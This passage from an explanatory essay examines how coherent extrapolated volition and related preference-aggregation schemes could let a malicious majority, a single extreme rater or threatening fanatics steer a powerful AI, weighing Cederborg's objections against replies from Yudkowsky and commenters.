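The distinction is sensible but easy to manipulate, because cooling the planet can also be described as preventing it from getting hotter. Designers would have to consider how many futures an action rules out, whatever its supporters call it. Choosing one exact temperature for everyone rules out a great many, so on this view 52% support would not be enough.

When spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down safely. Yudkowsky argues that people may not want anything coherent, and that an AI that forced an answer would no longer be finding out what they want. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference page on the proposal, adds that disagreement on one matter need not stop the AI from acting on another. For example, the AI could prevent deaths that nearly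 everyone wants prevented and still let people choose their own pizza toppings.

In the same essay, Yudkowsky makes the rules about coherence and influence optional, because requiring compromise could make a bad starting procedure too hard to replace. He also accepts that if 80% of people formed one selfish bloc, they might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refuses to rule this out with a list of rights, because he expects he would get at least three in ten wrong. The most he would allow is a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or stop the project.

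### A bloc of 51%

Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, describes a hypothetical case in which 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be sort of nice, all else being equal, for the AI to hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner would have the AI do it, because the 51%'s favourite outcome would win a head-to-head vote against any other, however little they cared about it.

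The argument is valid and covers ranked pairs, Copeland's rule and, at least without a penalty, the Nash learning that Maura-Rivero and colleagues studied. Instant runoff does not always elect a Condorcet winner, but it does here because the bloc's favourite has 51% of first-place votes.

The Borda rule may protect the minority, but only if the right options happen to be listed. Suppose the options are to harm the 49%, to leave everyone alone or to harm the 51%. The 51% rank them in that order. The 49% rank leaving everyone alone first, harming the 51% second and being harmed themselves last. Leaving everyone alone then has a Borda score of 0.745, against 0.51 for harming the 49%. But if nobody lists harming the 51% as an option, harming the 49% wins by 51 to 49.

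The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the bloc agrees about everything. If just over one in 51 members would rather leave the minority alone, the bloc loses its majority on that question. Members who disagree about whom to harm, or about what else the AI should do, may have no shared favourite. Cederborg replies that reflection could make blocs more united, because some people may value having the same values as the majority.

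### Adding up rescaled preferences

Counting how strongly people prefer each option seems to solve the problem. If each of 510 people gains 0.01 units from the harm and each of the other 490 loses 100, the total gain is 5.1 and the total loss is 49,000. This calculation requires a common scale for comparing different people's gains and losses. Variance normalisation provides one by rescaling each person's utilities to have the same variance across all the options, and then adds them up.

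Cederborg objects that this could hand control to one very unusual person. Suppose Bob gives one of n options a utility of 1 and every other option 0. The standard deviation of his utilities is √(n − 1)/n. Dividing by it makes the gap between his favourite and everything else

n / √(n − 1)

which is close to √n when n is large. Someone who gives half of the options 1 and the other half 0 has a standard deviation of ½, so after rescaling their gap is only 2.

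| Number of options | Bob's gap | Ordinary people he can outvote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10²² | 10¹¹ | 50 billion |

Bob needs about 2.6 × 10²⁰ options to outvote 8 billion people. The AI could have that many, because its options include every successor it could build. In one family of designs that Cederborg describes, each person's delegate gets anything from 0 to 10²⁰ votes, which allows 10⁴⁰ designs with only two people.

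The result depends on ordinary people liking a fair share of the options. If they like only one in a million, their own gap rises to about 1,000 and Bob needs around 6 × 10²⁵ options, which is still fewer than he has.

The objection doesn't apply if the AI instead sets the gap between each person's best and worst outcomes to 1. Bob would then have no more influence than anyone else. The 51% bloc would probably lose too, because harming the minority is a small part of what its members care about, whereas for the minority it is close to the worst possible outcome. But if the AI could do unimaginably terrible things, those things would take up most of an ordinary person's scale, and their everyday preferences would hardly count. Someone who didn't mind such horrors would have more say over everything else.

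### Bargaining against a random draw

A bloc that has only a weak desire to harm others might drop that demand if it could lose something by insisting. The parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition tries to create this risk. It borrows an idea that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009 for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each human has a delegate, and the delegates negotiate as if a random ballot would settle the matter, although the real decision is not random. The 51% bloc's delegates must therefore allow for a 49% chance that the other side will choose, which gives them good reason to compromise.

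In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Cederborg shows that this gives an advantage to people who want to do the most harm. Yudkowsky has conceded the point in a note on the Arbital page. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else, hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good, and having neither is worth 0. For each of the other 99%, the random ballot is worth

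0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

The other 99% do better to accept any agreement worth more to them than the ballot, even one that gives every resource to the 1%. A smaller group must threaten a worse harm. If the group's share of the population is t, the ballot becomes worthless to everyone else when the threatened harm is (1 − t)/t times as bad as heaven is good. That is 99 times for 1% of people and 999,999 times for one person in a million.

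These figures are the most the group could extract. If the delegates settled halfway between −0.01 and heaven, the other 99% would keep about half of what they could have had. Giving up the other half would still be a huge concession to people whose only advantage is their willingness to hurt others.

Banning threats would not solve this. In *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom suggests that delegates should not engage in blackmail, but admits that he has no full specification of the ban. Cederborg's fanatics would sincerely choose the harm if they won the draw, so they are not bluffing. Dropping the random ballot would remove their advantage, but would again let the 51% bloc do as it liked.

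A reviewer of the 2023 post points out that the same problem can arise in a small group, using an example of five people, cake and spanking. Suppose five friends use a group assistant that falls back on a random ballot. Four of them value a good dinner at 1 unit, and the fifth would choose an evening that each of the others values at −10. The ballot is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10, or −1.2, to each of the four. But if they can stay at home when the fifth friend wins, they avoid the bad evening and the ballot is worth 0.8.

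### Requiring that nobody be worse off

Delegates could be limited to bargaining over actions that make nobody worse off, known as Pareto improvements. This rules out hell, but Cederborg argues that it also rules out everything else. One person may sincerely think an AI that leaves heretics unpunished is worse than no AI. A heretic will object to being punished, so no action by the AI is acceptable to both.

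Two people are enough, and the world has about 8 billion. If each person had a one-in-a-billion chance of holding the first view, we would expect about eight people to hold it, and the chance that no one did would be 0.03%.

A commenter on Cederborg's post replies that large gains can outweigh spite. Suppose a machine can make 20 cakes for nine heretics and one fanatic, who dislikes each cake a heretic gets as much as he enjoys one of his own. If he gets 11 and each heretic gets one, he is ahead by 2 and they are each ahead by 1. Cederborg answers that no gain would outweigh some people's moral objections. One such person is enough to block everything, so the cake example shows that agreement is possible in some groups, but not that it is likely for all of humanity. After some debate, the commenter put the chance that no improvement exists at about 20%.

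The commenter also suggested judging actions against what would happen if the AI existed but did nothing. That would stop people vetoing everything just because they object to the AI's existence. Cederborg replies that some people would not regard an idle AI as in charge of the world, and would still prefer it to an AI that acted without punishing heretics.

His best example involves no malice. Two ancient Egyptian temples were built at different times from the same stones. One man believes that anyone with the power to do so must use the stones to rebuild the older temple, and another believes the same about the newer one. Each would rather lose the stones in an accident than see an AI leave the temple he favors unbuilt. One of them would veto whatever the AI did with the stones.

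This objection is probably correct for a strict veto, but an AI with no permitted action is much less dangerous than one that obeys a malicious bloc. People would lose the benefits the AI could have brought, including protection from other disasters. They would then be tempted to ignore some vetoes, and would need another rule to decide which ones.

### Excluding malice and giving individuals a veto

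One way to choose is to ignore preferences for other people's suffering. In the commenter's version, the AI would count people's wish for a man called Dave to stop cracking his knuckles, but disregard any wish for him to suffer. This would deal with the 51% bloc and with people who want to create hell for its own sake. Cederborg replies that someone might demand a particular treatment for heretics, or object to an AI that spared them, without wanting suffering as such, and nobody could list every motive of this kind.

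Designers could avoid judging motives by limiting what may happen to anyone, for example by guaranteeing a minimum level of well-being. But someone has to set that minimum before the AI starts, and Yudkowsky's worry about writing down the wrong rights applies to that too.

Cederborg prefers to give individuals a say over which preferences about them count. Under the rule in his 2023 post, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if the preference expresses concern for his well-being or he approves of counting it. The fanatics' delegates could then no longer threaten Steve.

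Cederborg also argues that this protection is incompatible with any AI that does what a group wants. Suppose everyone except Dave wants the AI to change him so he stops liking to crack his knuckles, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that follows the group would change Dave, while one that gives him a veto would leave him alone. The two designs conflict here only because the example leaves out people who value autonomy. A real group might well choose to give its members vetoes. Cederborg's stronger point is that people's protection should not depend on the group choosing to grant it.

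This kind of veto protects people from malice better than from indifference. The 52% who want to cool the planet may have no preference about Steve, even if the change ruins his farm. If his veto covers side effects, one farmer can stop the project, and the AI can again do almost nothing. If it doesn't, he has no protection from a narrow majority that never thought about him. For decisions like this, the designer still has to weigh stakes and reversibility.

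Yudkowsky also objects to starting with individual control because infants and people with Alzheimer's disease might not have wishes complex enough to include being rescued. He further argues that a collective system could later choose to give individuals control, but an individual system could not later become collective, so any mistake in its basic rules would be permanent. Cederborg's exception for concern about well-being partly answers the first objection, provided that somebody can define well-being.

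Arbital describes a third kind of protection, in which the AI would use the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors only to approve or reject the plan for humanity. After a rejection, the AI would remove any part of a person's extrapolated wishes that would disregard others if given unchecked power, then recalculate. A second rejection would shut the AI down. This could stop a malicious majority, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has.

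### Whether reflective people would want this

Yudkowsky expects reflection to make people's wishes more compatible. Enemies hate each other, so their hatreds tend to cancel, while goodwill towards everyone adds up. This is plausible if humanity divides into ten equal groups that each hate a different one. About 10% of people would support each hateful plan, and its victims would oppose it just as strongly. But this doesn't protect a group that 51% of people hate.

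The commenter who defended Pareto improvements suggests that many moral differences come from what people have experienced and learned, so those differences would shrink if everyone knew the same things. Cederborg doubts that new facts would change a person's core values. Neither has evidence about people who have gone through anything like the reflection Yudkowsky describes.

These doubts weaken some of Cederborg's objections far more than others. A 51% bloc would need about 4.1 billion people to keep the same malicious wish after learning and thinking a great deal more, which is hard to believe. But optimism about most people doesn't answer three other objections. Variance normalisation fails if there is a single Bob, and the rule that nobody may be worse off fails if two people have incompatible demands. The bargaining problem requires only a small group with a terrible enough threat.

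### What applies to present systems

Another commenter, Seth Herd, thinks developers are much more likely to build AI that follows instructions than AI that acts on humanity's combined wishes. Cederborg accepts that instruction-following AI may come first, but points out that people could later use it to build the other kind. Arbital recommends roughly that order, starting with a more limited AI, because coherent extrapolated volition is too difficult for a first attempt.

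Milder versions of all four problems can already occur.

| Problem | In a present system | What overwhelming power adds |
|---|---|---|
| A 51% bloc | Nash learning with a weak penalty nearly always tells a joke that 51% find slightly funny and 49% find degrading | Nobody can switch to another product |
| Variance normalisation | Someone who rates one of 100 responses at the top and the rest at the bottom can outvote five people | Enough options for one person to outvote everyone |
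| Bargaining against a random ballot | One member of a group gets concessions by wanting something the others would hate | Nobody can leave, and the threatened harm has almost no limit |
| Nobody may be worse off | With millions of users, somebody objects to every new default, so the old one stays | Doing nothing could let a global disaster happen |

The first two problems can arise from a particular method of combining preferences even if the AI isn't powerful, so a designer can test for them now. The bargaining problem is usually mild as long as people can walk away. The last problem is minor for a chatbot because its developer can let users choose their own settings.

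An auditor can test for the first problem by adding gains and losses to the audit's 26-to-24 profiles, so that the 26 gain 0.01 units from an option and the 24 lose 100. An assistant that recommends this option is relying on the 24 to refuse.
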